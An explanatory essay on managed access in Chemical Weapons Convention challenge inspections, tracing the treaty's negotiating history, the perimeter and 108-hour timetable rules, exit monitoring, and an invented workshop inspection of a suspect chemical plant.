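# Managed access in challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

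## What a challenge inspection is and how limits on access entered the treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1993 treaty in force since April 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks that they comply. Its inspectors ordinarily visit sites that governments have reported. The Convention also provides for challenge inspections, a harsher check that no state has yet requested. A member state that suspects another of cheating can request an inspection of any site there, whether a chemical plant, an air base or a nuclear weapons factory. The suspected state cannot refuse the inspection, but it can negotiate how much the inspectors see. These negotiated limits are called managed access.

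### What the Convention bans and how the OPCW checks

Under Article I, every member state undertakes never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, make military preparations to use them, or help anyone else do these things. The ban applies "under any circumstances". The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* interprets this phrase as ruling out even retaliation in kind, and as covering civil wars and state-sponsored terrorism as well as wars between states.

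The definition of a chemical weapon makes inspectors' work harder because it depends partly on what the holder intends. Article II covers every toxic chemical and every precursor (an ingredient used to make a toxic chemical), unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Shells, bombs and spray tanks also count if they were specifically designed to cause harm by releasing such chemicals. The same substance can therefore be lawful in one building and a weapon in the next. The definition also covers toxic chemicals that nobody has invented yet. But a list of the chemicals at a site is not enough to determine whether the site is legal, so inspectors usually have to visit it.

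WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) lists four kinds of OPCW checks: assessing states' declarations, regularly inspecting declared sites, carrying out challenge inspections on request and investigating alleged use. According to *Fundamental Provisions*, by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, members must declare any chemical weapons and related facilities they have had since 1946, along with plants that handle certain chemicals above set amounts. OPCW inspectors then visit the declared facilities in routine inspections to check that the declarations are true. By mid-June 1999, two years after the treaty took effect, the OPCW had carried out more than 500 inspections in 29 member states, including 120 at commercial plants, according to arms control analyst Amy Smithson's *Still Rudderless*.

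Routine inspections cover only the sites a state has declared to the OPCW, so a government could keep a secret arsenal out of their reach by not declaring it. Challenge inspections are meant to close that gap. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey, California, they may take place at any facility, declared or undeclared. They also begin with one government accusing another, whereas routine inspections imply no suspicion.

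The requesting state is the government making the accusation, and the inspected state is the one that has the site on its territory or under its control. The inspection team comes from the Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the part of the treaty's annex that holds the detailed rules, limits the team to people whom the OPCW's Director-General has specially designated for the task. The requesting state may also send an observer, who is not a member of the team and may be a citizen of that state or of a third country. Under the Convention's *Article IX*, the inspected state should as a rule accept the observer. It may refuse, but the final report then records the refusal.

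### The right to inspect anywhere without delay

Article IX gives each member state the right to request a challenge inspection of any facility or location in another member's territory, or in any other place under that member's jurisdiction or control, and to have it "conducted anywhere without delay". The inspected state "shall permit" the inspection, and no clause allows it to decline.

A state may request a challenge inspection only to clear up questions about possible violations of the Convention, and the request must include the information that gave rise to the concern. Governments should, whenever possible, first try to settle their doubts by talking to each other, and a state that receives a request for clarification has 10 days to answer. This step is recommended but not required, so a state can request an inspection without it.

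The requesting state presents its request simultaneously to the Director-General and the Executive Council, a body of 41 OPCW member states. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and passes it to the inspected state at least 12 hours before the team's planned arrival at the point of entry, usually an airport. The Council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the Convention. Since the team cannot arrive less than 12 hours after the request is made, the Council can no longer stop the inspection by the time the team lands.

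The Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of all its members, not just of those voting, vote to do so. It has 41 members, so this takes 31 votes. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, the 31 votes must come from the other 39 members, and the inspection goes ahead if nine of them vote against stopping it, abstain or are absent. An inspected state with many supporters on the Council could still lose the vote simply because some of them did not receive instructions in time. Article IX expressly bars the Council from delaying the inspection by debating it.

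The team's final report goes to every member state. It presents the facts the team found and assesses how much access and cooperation the inspected state gave. The Council then considers whether anyone broke the Convention, whether the request stayed within its scope, and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. A state that abused this right may have to pay part of the inspection's cost.

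Article IX also gives the inspected state some protection. The state must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance. It must also provide access within the requested site, but only to establish the relevant facts, and it may act to protect sensitive installations and confidential information unrelated to the Convention. The inspectors must be no more intrusive than their task requires.

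Under managed access, the inspection team and the inspected state negotiate the extent and form of access to each place. The state may withhold part of what the team wants to see to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but it must make every reasonable effort to agree with the team on another way to establish the facts.

It took negotiators eight years to get the right to look anywhere and the right to conceal things into the same article of the treaty.

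### The American draft of 1984

Talks on a chemical weapons ban were stuck on verification throughout the 1970s. Governments had agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972 without any inspections, officially because these weapons had so little military value that a state would gain little by cheating. For chemical weapons, however, Western governments wanted mandatory on-site inspections. The Soviet Union and its allies preferred to rely mainly on national means of verification, and held that a state could accept or refuse a request for an inspection. In 1982 the Soviet government accepted regular international inspection of the destruction of stockpiles, but not mandatory inspections on request. Bernauer (1990) traces these positions in detail in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide to the talks from the UN's disarmament research institute.

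On 18 April 1984 George Bush, then US vice-president, presented a complete draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum where the talks took place. In his speech, printed in the Conference's *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting* (1984), he said that before states could trust a ban, they would have to know that all declared stocks and factories were gone and that there were no others. Inspectors could watch the declared ones being eliminated. Undeclared ones would be harder to rule out, because chemical weapons are easy to hide, look almost exactly like ordinary munitions, and come from plants that resemble ordinary chemical plants.

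The United States proposed what Bush called an "open invitation", under which each party would open all its military, government-owned and government-controlled facilities to international inspection at short notice. Bush acknowledged that all governments have secrets and that such openness would have drawbacks, but said the United States was willing to accept them.

This sounded strange at the time. As Smithson points out, states then monitored arms control agreements only with their own satellites and other intelligence. American and Soviet inspectors had never made even a routine visit to each other's sites, and would not begin until 1988, under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

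The draft gave inspectors less access than its reputation suggests. Bernauer describes two tracks. Article X provided for inspections that a state could not refuse, with 48 hours' notice, but only at government and military facilities. Article XI covered all other facilities, where the state could refuse. The drafters made this distinction because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and they wanted to preserve private owners' right to keep inspectors out.

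As a second restriction, an accusing state could not trigger an Article X inspection by itself. The request would go to a Fact-Finding Panel of diplomats from five countries, two Western, two socialist and one non-aligned, with the United States and the Soviet Union both guaranteed seats. The panel would decide whether the inspection took place. Bernauer calls the panel a political filter, and most delegations, including most Western ones, opposed it as discriminatory.

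Soviet officials quickly attacked the distinction between public and private property. Tass, the Soviet news agency, complained that all Soviet chemical works belonged to the state and so would be open to inspection, while most of the American chemical industry was private and would not be, according to *U.S. plan magnifies checks* (1984) in The Press, a New Zealand newspaper. A Soviet booklet of the same year, now online as the Marxists Internet Archive's *To Ban Chemical Weapons*, made the same complaint at greater length and added that inspectors would gain access to military and commercial secrets at sites unrelated to chemical weapons. The booklet gives the notice period as 24 hours, not 48. The complaint about private industry had some force, and in April 1986 the United States widened Article X to cover any facility, private or public, that supplied goods or services to the government.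 Soviet diplomats were still asking in 1989 for all private plants to be covered, including the foreign plants of American companies.

The draft came to be known as "anytime, anywhere" despite these limits, probably in part because the phrase was close to the truth for the Soviet Union. The state owned all industry there, so "government-owned" meant nearly everywhere, and the Soviet booklet described the plan as access to any place and any facility. Another reason is that the negotiations moved towards the slogan. Soviet-bloc resistance gave way in the second half of the 1980s, above all in 1987. In 1989 consultations among the delegations produced a text under which inspections could take place "anywhere, at any time and without delay", with no right of refusal. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) quotes that text. After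 that it was natural to read the phrase back into the original draft.

American officials came to resent the label. Covington (1991), an article by the senior chemical officer on the US Joint Staff, calls it "ominous" and argues that it went well beyond the original American intent. Smithson, however, uses it to describe the 1984 draft. Covington is right about the draft's wording, which allowed private owners to refuse access and a panel to block inspections. But the US government had announced an open invitation, so it is unsurprising that people understood the proposal that way.

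The Soviet booklet offered a less charitable theory, that the Americans had designed the draft to be rejected so that Congress would then pay for new chemical weapons. Later events do not settle whether this was true. The US government retreated once its proposal looked likely to succeed, as one would expect if it had been bluffing. But by then most delegations had accepted inspections that could not be refused and had rejected the panel that was supposed to filter them, so the Americans faced a more open regime than the one they had drafted.

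### The British idea of managed access

The British had meanwhile been working on what to do when foreign inspectors arrive at a secret site. Graham Cooper, technical adviser to the British delegation, explained their thinking in *Inspections on Request* (1990). Delegates were by then calling challenge inspections "inspections on request", which sounded less hostile. A request might name an ammunition depot, a nuclear missile assembly plant or a military command complex. Cooper wrote that denying a site's existence would not be a plausible option, even if its existence was secret. The observer would make matters worse, because a citizen of the accusing state might be watching the inspection.

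The British developed their approach through six rehearsals at their own sites. Before an inspection, the host would decide the minimum it had to conceal for security reasons about each sensitive missile, aircraft or room. Its first offer of access could be quite restrictive and might be enough. If it was not, the host would allow more access in steps, up to the limit it had set. The techniques included covering equipment and letting the inspectors choose a fraction of the rooms or buildings to enter.

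Cooper's case for this was as much psychological as technical. The less time inspectors spend on a site, the less they are likely to learn by accident, so a host with secrets wants them to leave soon. Obstructing them keeps them there longer because it makes them suspect that the host is hiding something. A host who readily grants reasonable requests builds goodwill, which helps when the team asks to see something the host really cannot show. This argument is persuasive for an honest inspector at an innocent site, but less useful for a guilty site, where a host with a hidden stockpile could be just as polite.

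Managed access was one of several ways to limit inspectors' access. East Germany had suggested inspections in increasingly intrusive stages, with the team moving to the next stage only if it still had doubts. Another option was to let the suspected state offer other evidence instead of full access, or instead of any access. The treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe went further and let a state refuse a challenge inspection, so long as it gave all reasonable assurance that the area held no forbidden equipment. Managed access differed from these alternatives because the inspectors always got in. According to Greco, the draft protocol on inspection procedures included the concept by 1991.

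But the 1989 text left the hardest questions open: whether the suspected state would negotiate with the inspection team or with the government that had accused it, and whether the team, the Director-General or the suspected state would have the final say if they failed to agree.

### The proposal of July 1991

On 13 May 1991 Bush, by then president, gave up two positions that had held up the talks for years. The United States would no longer reserve the right to retaliate with chemical weapons or insist on keeping two percent of its stockpile until every state capable of making such weapons had joined the treaty. Challenge inspections were now the main obstacle to finishing the treaty by mid-1992, as Bush wanted. *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer*, published in The Christian Science Monitor that week, reported that observers of the talks already saw signs that the Americans were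 looking for a compromise, perhaps along the lines of the British idea.

On 15 July the United States proposed a compromise, a new plan for challenge inspections co-sponsored by Britain, Japan and Australia, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament. Ten days later an opposition member asked the Foreign Office minister Douglas Hogg whether the government still supported inspections anytime, anywhere and without right of refusal. Hogg replied that it regarded "intrusive challenge inspections" as essential, but he did not say they should be anytime, anywhere or without right of refusal.

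Under the plan, as Covington describes it, the accusing state would name the suspected violation and the place, and draw a line around the site on a map. The two sides would agree on a provisional boundary, then negotiate the final one and a plan for what the inspectors could do inside it. The inspectors would wait outside during these talks, which could last up to six and a half days. The suspected state would have the final say on what the inspectors saw. It could restrict or deny access to particular areas or buildings, but would then have to find some other way to satisfy the inspectors' concerns. A challenge could still be aimed at any place at any time, Covington wrote, but the suspected state kept "some right of refusal". According to Greco, critics objected most to the fact that nobody could fix the boundary without the suspected state's approval.

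The American motive was fear of spying. In August 1991 the Deseret News, summarising a New York Times article, reported that officials feared other countries might use the inspections to pry into military secrets while pretending to look for chemical stocks. They worried in particular about the plants and laboratories developing stealth aircraft, which radar has difficulty detecting. The fear had some basis, since an accusation would be easy to make, the inspectors would be foreigners, and some of what a visitor can learn at such a plant is visible at a glance. Covington considered the problem from the viewpoint of a base commander, who would have to prove to strangers that no forbidden activity was going on without revealing anything else about the unit's mission.

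The loudest objections came from American allies, including France and Germany, which wanted a more intrusive regime. People in Geneva called the proposal the "Gang of Four" plan. China and the non-aligned countries, which had their own concerns about intrusive inspections, unexpectedly supported it. Some critics thought the plan would make verification impossible and produce a second Biological Weapons Convention, a ban with no means of checking compliance.

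Critics worried that delay and limits on access would help the guilty, and Covington's own article illustrates why. Covington expected commanders to hide sensitive items unrelated to chemical weapons, or even remove them from the site, before the inspectors entered. But a commander with six days to move a secret radar could also use that time to move nerve gas shells. Inspectors waiting at the fence cannot tell what a covered truck is carrying unless they have the right to look inside. Canvas covers raise the same difficulty, because they can hide chemical weapons as well as unrelated secrets.

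The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty*, from a conservative think tank in Washington, raised the opposite objection. It argued that no inspectors could catch a violator who was serious about concealment, since many of the chemicals concerned have peaceful uses in fertilisers and pesticides. If that is right, the concessions of 1991 gave away nothing of value. But inspections were never supposed to make detection certain. Bush had argued in 1984 that they deter cheating by creating a risk of detection. That risk can put off a government thinking of building a secret arsenal even if it isn't sure of getting caught, and a week's warning makes the risk a good deal smaller.

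### The text agreed in 1992

The last stage of the negotiations moved quickly. In February 1992 the German foreign minister wrote to every member of the Conference on Disarmament about the chemical weapons talks, and on 12 March Australia submitted a complete proposed convention (both are in a Conference list of documents). The chairman of the negotiating committee held separate consultations on challenge inspections and on the size and voting rules of the Executive Council. A full chairman's text, the Conference's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), was ready by 10 August, and the Conference finished its work on the treaty in early September.

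The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* credits this speed to American concessions, including the decision to drop "any time, anywhere" inspections. That explanation fits the support for the 1991 plan from China and the non-aligned countries. But it is incomplete, because the same plan upset France and Germany, and the agreed text moved partly back towards their position.

The clearest change from the 1991 plan is that the inspected state lost its right of refusal. Under Article IX, it must provide access within the site the requesting state has asked to inspect. It can dispute where the boundary should run, but it can no longer keep inspectors out by withholding its agreement. The wait also became shorter. The rules in the annex require access within 108 hours (four and a half days) of the team's arrival at the point of entry, whereas the 1991 plan allowed six and a half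 days for negotiation alone. Because 108 hours is still long enough to move many shells, the change only partly answered the critics' objection.

Negotiators also settled how to deal with frivolous accusations, which the four sponsors had left open. The American draft of 1984 required a five-country panel to approve an inspection of a government site. Under the 1992 text, the inspection goes ahead unless 31 governments agree within half a day to stop it. Some non-aligned countries had not wanted an observer at all, and the compromise already described allows the inspected state to refuse one but puts the refusal on record.

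Much more of the 1991 plan survived in the rules for access inside the site's perimeter. The inspected state may still propose arrangements short of full access and protect what has nothing to do with chemical weapons. Under Article IX, it must negotiate with the inspection team, not with the state that accused it. The 1991 plan explicitly gave the inspected state the final decision, whereas Article IX requires every reasonable effort to reach agreement but names no one to settle disagreements. A government can withhold some access under these rules without refusing the inspection, but the team must report to all member states how much access it got.

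## The perimeter and the timetable

Before inspectors can negotiate access to particular rooms and buildings, they must agree with the inspected state on the site's perimeter, and the state must take them there. Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex sets the rules for both steps. If the state never declared the site, it has up to five days after learning the location to let the team in. How much a guilty state can remove in that time depends largely on who monitors the exits and when the monitoring begins.

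### Drawing the perimeter

A request for a challenge inspection must give the state to be inspected, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, the suspected violation and the observer. The requesting state can withhold the site's location until the Director-General needs it to give the inspected state 12 hours' notice. According to the U.S. government's analysis, this is meant to keep the inspected state from learning the location early. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) points out that withholding the location helps less against a guilty state, which knows exactly where it is breaking the treaty. The book records a workshop in Washington at which 28 experts from eight countries talked through an imaginary inspection.

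The requesting state identifies the site by its coordinates, if possible to the nearest second of latitude and longitude (roughly 30 metres on the ground, or less). If it can, it also draws a line around the site, called the requested perimeter. This line must run at least 10 metres outside any building and may not cut through a security fence. If it encloses a fenced area, it must run at least 10 metres outside the fence. A government working from satellite pictures may get some of this wrong, in which case the inspection team redraws the line.

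The 10-metre rule protects buildings from forced entry. The inspected state must provide access within the requested perimeter, but in the U.S. government's reading it can still keep inspectors out of particular buildings there. If the perimeter could follow the walls of a single building, access within it would mean access to the building's interior, and the requesting state could force entry by drawing the perimeter that way.

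The inspected state can accept the requested perimeter or propose an alternative within 24 hours of the inspection team's arrival at the point of entry. The alternative must contain the whole of the requested perimeter, so the state cannot use it to exclude a suspected building. It should also stay close to the requested perimeter, and the state should use at least two of the three methods listed in the annex to achieve this: enclose an area that is not significantly larger, keep a short and uniform distance between the two perimeters, or leave part of the requested perimeter visible from the alternative one.

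Because the provision says "should", the U.S. government concludes that an inspected state may draw the alternative perimeter wherever it likes, as long as the requested one lies inside. If the inspection team objects and the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the alternative perimeter becomes the final one. A state that refuses to compromise therefore gets the perimeter it proposed, but it must still open the area originally requested as well as any area it has added.

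A state may have honest reasons to ask inspectors to look at a larger area. Inspectors may work in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter while they wait to go in, and the state may want to keep that band away from a sensitive building that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. For legal reasons, the United States wanted to be able to put the perimeter on public land, so that inspectors would not be on private property without the owner's permission. Some disputes arise only because a faxed map shows less than the ground does, and the two sides may have to work out which side of a road the perimeter follows.

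A dishonest state might enlarge the perimeter to spread the search over more ground. As Tucker explains, a larger site has more places to hide things taken out of the suspect building, and inspectors without good intelligence may struggle to find them. A larger perimeter also makes it easier to move things unseen, because the inspectors watch traffic at the perimeter. A truck can carry drums from the suspect building to a shed near the edge of the enlarged site without passing an inspector. Once inside, the inspectors may search the shed if they think to look there.

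### How the hours add up

Under Part X, time runs from the team's arrival at the point of entry. Talks there about the perimeter may last up to 24 hours, and the inspected state must get the team to the site within 36 hours. If the site is remote, the journey can start as early as 12 hours after the team's arrival, which leaves up to 24 hours for travel. On reaching the site, the team may use its own location-finding equipment to check that it is in the right place.

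If the two sides still disagree about the perimeter, they can go on negotiating at the site for up to 72 hours. Together with the first 36 hours, this makes 108, which is also the deadline for letting the team in. With the minimum 12 hours' notice before the team lands, the inspected state has up to 120 hours between learning the location and opening the site.

The inspection then lasts at most 84 hours, including nights but not the briefings before and after, unless the inspected state agrees to extend it. Tucker's experts expected each inspector to spend eight hours of every 24 inspecting, eight on reports and support work, and eight resting, or about 28 hours of inspection per person. Chemical analysis takes up much of the 84 hours. The team needs four to six hours to set up its laboratory, and it should collect samples at least 48 hours before the end to be sure of having results before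 it leaves. The OPCW's staff estimated that a team could collect and analyse only five to seven samples on site.

Declared facilities get much less warning. For most of them, the boundary in the state's declaration is the final perimeter, so there is usually nothing to negotiate. The team must reach it within 24 hours of landing, and only a briefing of at most three hours may come before access. *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a bulletin from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that would escort inspectors at American companies, sets out the limits for each case. The table compares an undeclared site where the two sides cannot agree on the perimeter with a declared facility where the inspected state accepts the requested one.

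| Latest time, in hours after the team lands | Undeclared site | Declared facility |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected state starts recording exits | 12 | 12 |
| Team reaches the site and starts watching exits | 36 | 24 |
| Final perimeter | 108 | 24 |
| Access | 108 | 27 |
| End of inspection | 192 | 111 |

If the two sides agree at the airport on an alternative perimeter for a declared facility, the bulletin puts access at 39 hours and the end of the inspection at 123 hours.

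The faster timetable applies to declared sites where states have made, stored or destroyed chemical weapons, and to declared plants handling chemicals on the treaty's three lists, or Schedules, above certain amounts. The Schedules range from nerve agents and other chemicals with little use except as weapons (Schedule 1) to chemicals that industry makes in bulk (Schedule 3). Declared laboratories and other facilities that develop chemical weapons get a little longer, with up to 12 hours for negotiation at the site and access by hour 36. The many ordinary chemical plants that have to report their production but handle nothing on the Schedules follow the slower timetable for undeclared sites. The slower timetable also applies to the land around a declared plant, even when the same company owns both.

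A state thus has up to 120 hours' warning of an inspection at a site it never declared, but only 39 hours' warning at most of the sites it did declare. This seems backwards, since a state that wanted to cheat would be more likely to do it at an undeclared site. The U.S. government explained that a challenge inspection of a declared facility should not come with more warning than a routine inspection there, which takes 39 to 123 hours from notice to access. It also judged that declared facilities usually have fewer unrelated secrets to protect. The extra time is reasonable for an undeclared missile factory whose managers have never met an OPCW inspector, but the same rule also gives it to a secret nerve gas plant.

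### Watching the exits

Exit monitoring is meant to stop a guilty state from removing evidence while the inspection team waits for access. No later than 12 hours after the team lands, the inspected state must start recording every vehicle that leaves the requested perimeter by land, air or water. It can use traffic logs, photographs or videos, and it gives these records to the team. The team takes over the monitoring when it reaches the perimeter.

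With the minimum notice, nobody has to record anything for the first 24 hours after the inspected state learns the location. For up to another 24 hours, the only record may be the inspected state's own. According to Tucker, the OPCW considers this self-monitoring "utterly lacking in credibility". The inspected state can make it more credible by driving a few inspectors to the site early to keep the log, but is not obliged to. The requesting state may have a better record, because it knows before the inspected state does when the notice will arrive and, if it has satellites, can try to watch the site during those two days.

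Once the team is at the perimeter, it may identify the vehicle exits, log and film the traffic, and travel along the perimeter under escort to check that nothing is leaving elsewhere. It may also use monitoring instruments and take samples of air, soil and waste water in the 50-metre band, but directional instruments must point inward. These rights are valuable because all sampling inside the perimeter is subject to negotiation. If a suspect factory discharges its waste through the band, the team can test that waste before entering the site. But the farther out the inspected state has drawn the perimeter, the farther the band is from the buildings the team wants to inspect.

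The team may also inspect vehicles as they leave, subject to managed access, so the inspected state can limit what the inspectors see in a truck. The annex gives the team a right to inspect "vehicular traffic", and the U.S. government says its negotiators insisted on this phrase so that the team would have no right to inspect each vehicle.

People leaving the site are exempt from inspection, and so are their personal cars. The team also may not inspect anyone or anything going in. The U.S. government takes "personal passenger vehicles" to include small trucks and recreational vehicles that belong to individuals, but not commercial, military or government vehicles. The exemption helped the government avoid a conflict with the Fourth Amendment, but an employee could use it to drive incriminating papers off the site. Tucker describes a trial inspection at a commercial chemical plant during a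 change of shift, when dozens of vehicles left at once. The inspectors could not check them all and concentrated on tankers and large trucks carrying drums.

How much this matters depends on what the state wants to hide. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994) reported that 100 tons of agent or less might be enough for a country planning to fight its neighbours, and that a single ton could have serious effects in terrorist hands. If a small private truck carries half a ton, removing one ton takes two trips, while removing 100 tons takes 200, which would stand out in any accurate traffic log. A notebook, a computer disk or a laboratory flask would fit in a coat pocket, which the inspectors are not allowed to search.

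### The timetable at the Chamberlain plant

The Washington workshop applied these rules to an invented country, the Democratic Independent Republic of Erehwon, or D.I.R.E. The suspect site is the Chamberlain Facility, an undeclared, state-owned chemical complex of about 700 acres with about 50 structures and four gates. A worker has told an American doctor that a plant there makes "gas warfare agents". American intelligence has intercepted an argument between two managers about a shortage of raw materials, one of which is an ingredient of nerve agents, and infrared images show unusual activity at night. The United States requests an inspection on the morning of 1 July 2002.

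The OPCW wants to send 30 inspectors but cannot find enough seats on one flight. An advance party of four lands at 17:00 on 2 July, 13 hours after D.I.R.E. received notice, and the other 26 follow the next day. The workshop's experts thought that an advance party should have enough people to watch every entrance, plus one, which would mean five at Chamberlain. In the scenario, the advance party does not help, because D.I.R.E. keeps it at the airport until the others have landed and D.I.R.E. officials have examined the equipment. D.I.R.E. is entitled to do this as long as it gets the team to the site by hour 36.

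At 09:00 on 3 July, D.I.R.E. proposes a larger perimeter that moves the line outwards at the railway, the highway and the river. Part of the 50-metre band would then fall on public land. An hour later, the OPCW tells the advance party to accept, provided the line follows the other bank of the river. D.I.R.E. agrees at 21:00, four hours past the treaty's time limit for perimeter talks at the airport. The inspectors set off by bus that night and arrive near the site at 02:00 on 4 July, 33 hours after the advance party landed.

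By 05:00 the inspectors have had their briefing, the perimeter is final and everyone is in place. D.I.R.E.'s representative then tells them they may enter at 05:00 on 7 July, 108 hours after the advance party's arrival. For three days the inspectors watch the gates and keep a lookout on the highway bridge to watch the fence along the river.

The 84 hours run from 05:00 on 7 July to 17:00 on 10 July, and the team loses some of that time. On 8 July it finds that D.I.R.E. has told every employee except the manager to stay at home. D.I.R.E. says this will let the inspectors move around more freely and seal all but one of the gates. But the inspectors also have hardly anyone to interview, and they have to wait outside several buildings while someone looks for the keys. On 9 July D.I.R.E. limits them to five randomly chosen rooms out of 15 in the research laboratory.

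On 10 July D.I.R.E. refuses to let the team sample what look like drums of chemical waste. Permission would already have come late, because the team needed samples by about 17:00 on 8 July to be sure of finishing the analysis on site. Later samples might have required an extension or an outside laboratory. A state can therefore make it much harder to test a drum just by negotiating slowly.

### Whether the inspected state may use all 108 hours

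D.I.R.E. treated the 108 hours as time it was entitled to use. The annex requires access "as soon as possible, but in any case not later than 108 hours" after arrival. According to Tucker, the US Department of Defense considered the full period an absolute right, but others disputed this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's timetable allows 108 hours at an undeclared site even when the two sides have agreed on the perimeter by hour 24, but it lists maximum times and so does not settle whether the full period is a right.

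The wording favours the Pentagon's critics. If every state could wait 108 hours regardless of circumstances, the words "as soon as possible" would have no effect. But it would be hard to prove that a state had waited too long, since the state knows much better than the inspectors how long its preparations take.

A government may really need time for some of those preparations, such as finding out who owns a site, obtaining a decent map and putting away secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. In the United States it may also need to go to court. Current regulations of the Bureau of Industry and Security give a facility four hours to answer a request for consent, and if it refuses, the government seeks a criminal warrant. Tucker notes that if a site has several owners and they all refuse, the government needs a separate warrant for each. D.I.R.E. could hardly cite any of these reasons for delay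 at Chamberlain, which it owned, though it did have confidential government work in the laboratory.

If the Pentagon is right, the inspectors also have less reason to compromise over the perimeter. The team at Chamberlain accepted most of D.I.R.E.'s perimeter line because it hoped to reach the site quickly. It could have held out and still reached the alternative perimeter by hour 36, and access would have been due at hour 108 either way. The team's main remedy for an unnecessary delay is to describe it in the final report.

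### What evidence survives five days

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported that American intelligence agencies thought a state could thwart inspections of undeclared sites by combining the permitted delays with managed access. The agencies had good reason to worry, though a five-day delay threatens some kinds of evidence more than others. A state can remove or destroy papers and small samples in an afternoon, and computer files even faster. Moving drums and filled shells requires trucks, so a state would want to do it in the first two days, before inspectors reach the gates.

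A secret weapons store is therefore the hardest kind of site to catch. The committee said that keeping undeclared stocks was probably the easiest significant violation to carry out, since a country that already has the weapons needs little more than a small, nondescript building to put them in. If trucks remove the weapons in time, the inspectors may find only an empty warehouse, which is weak evidence of a violation.

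A factory is harder to clear. Reactors, pipes and waste systems are heavy, and removing them within five days would probably leave visible gaps. Leaving them in place would not necessarily expose a violation, because a lawful plant may use similar equipment. Inspectors would then want to test for traces of what the equipment had made. A study cited by the committee, led by the former US arms control official Kathleen Bailey, suggested that skilled chemists could defeat these tests by diluting the traces, masking them with other chemicals or washing the equipment with something that turns them into less suspicious substances. These methods work best if the chemists know how the inspectors will analyse the samples, and the committee thought they might know.

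Karen Jansen, a US Army officer who had led United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, was more optimistic. In an essay that the committee quotes, Jansen wrote that trained inspectors had little difficulty telling when something was wrong, even though Iraq had months to clean up sites it could expect them to visit. In a sugar factory in Mosul, they found machinery for making chemical bomb casings. Jansen acknowledged that being able to arrive without notice had helped the inspectors. American intelligence analysts were more pessimistic about the same inspections. They said the UN was unlikely to establish how many chemical weapons Iraq had made or kept, even with unrestricted photography and sampling.

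The two judgements are compatible, because inspectors can notice a cover-up without being able to tell what was hidden. Noticing one may be enough to make a challenge inspection useful. The requesting state already has a suspicion, and signs of a hasty clean-up would give other governments a reason to share it. Those signs would be much weaker grounds for sanctions than a captured shell.

Business records may last longer than chemicals. Tucker's experts wanted inspection teams to include people who could audit production logs, overtime sheets, purchase orders and invoices. A ledger can be burned within five days, but forging a complete and consistent set of records is harder, and suppliers may hold copies of the invoices. At Chamberlain, most of the complex officially operates from 06:00 to 19:00. If infrared images show activity there at night, an auditor can ask for records of who was on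 shift, what they were paid and which raw materials they used.

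## The right to withhold access and the duty to answer the suspicion

Being admitted to the site does not entitle inspectors to enter any particular building. Paragraphs 38 to 52 of Part X govern their further access. The inspected state has a good deal of freedom to withhold access, but whenever it does, it must try to answer the suspicion in some other way.

### What the inspected state owes

Under paragraph 38 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on challenge inspections, the inspected state must provide access within the perimeter, but it negotiates with the inspection team how much access to give to each place. Paragraph 41 requires the state to allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account any constitutional limits on searches or on interference with property. The state may also take the measures necessary to protect national security, but it may not invoke either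 exception to hide a violation.

Under paragraph 42, a state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to provide "alternative means" of clearing up the concern behind the inspection. Paragraph 49 applies this duty to each building, container or vehicle that the team could not fully inspect. The state must try to demonstrate that none of these has anything to do with the suspected violation.

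The negotiations cover what inspectors may do at a site as well as where they may go. On routine inspections, OPCW inspectors have a general right to interview staff, read records, take photographs and collect samples. According to the U.S. government's analysis of the treaty, paragraph 47 replaces these rights in a challenge inspection with an obligation to negotiate. At an undeclared site, such as a suspected secret nerve gas plant, the team therefore needs the state's agreement for all of these activities.

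The 1991 draft of the treaty would have given the inspection team more control. As Greco describes it, the inspected state could suggest changes to the inspection plan, but the inspectors made the final decision. In the finished treaty, the team still writes the plan and only has to consider the state's suggestions. But the plan no longer determines what happens inside the perimeter, because the two sides negotiate that separately.

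It is also hard for the team to dispute a state's decision to withhold something. The Confidentiality Annex, the part of the treaty on protecting secrets, allows states to take the measures "they deem necessary", provided they still meet their obligations to demonstrate compliance. Paragraph 41 instead allows "such measures as are necessary" for national security, which suggests that an outsider could check whether they were. According to the U.S. government, the treaty does not define a "sensitive installation", so a state can interpret the term broadly. The state must have a legitimate reason for invoking national security, but it does not have to tell the inspectors what it is. In practice, the team can argue mainly about what the state offers in return for withholding access.

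### What the inspectors owe

The inspectors also have duties, which should make the state less nervous about letting them in. They must start with the least intrusive procedures they consider acceptable and move to more intrusive ones only as they think necessary. They may use only the methods needed to clarify the suspicion, and they may not look for or record information clearly unrelated to it. They may not keep anything they collect and later find irrelevant. They must also consider the state's proposals for protecting its secrets, whenever it makes them.

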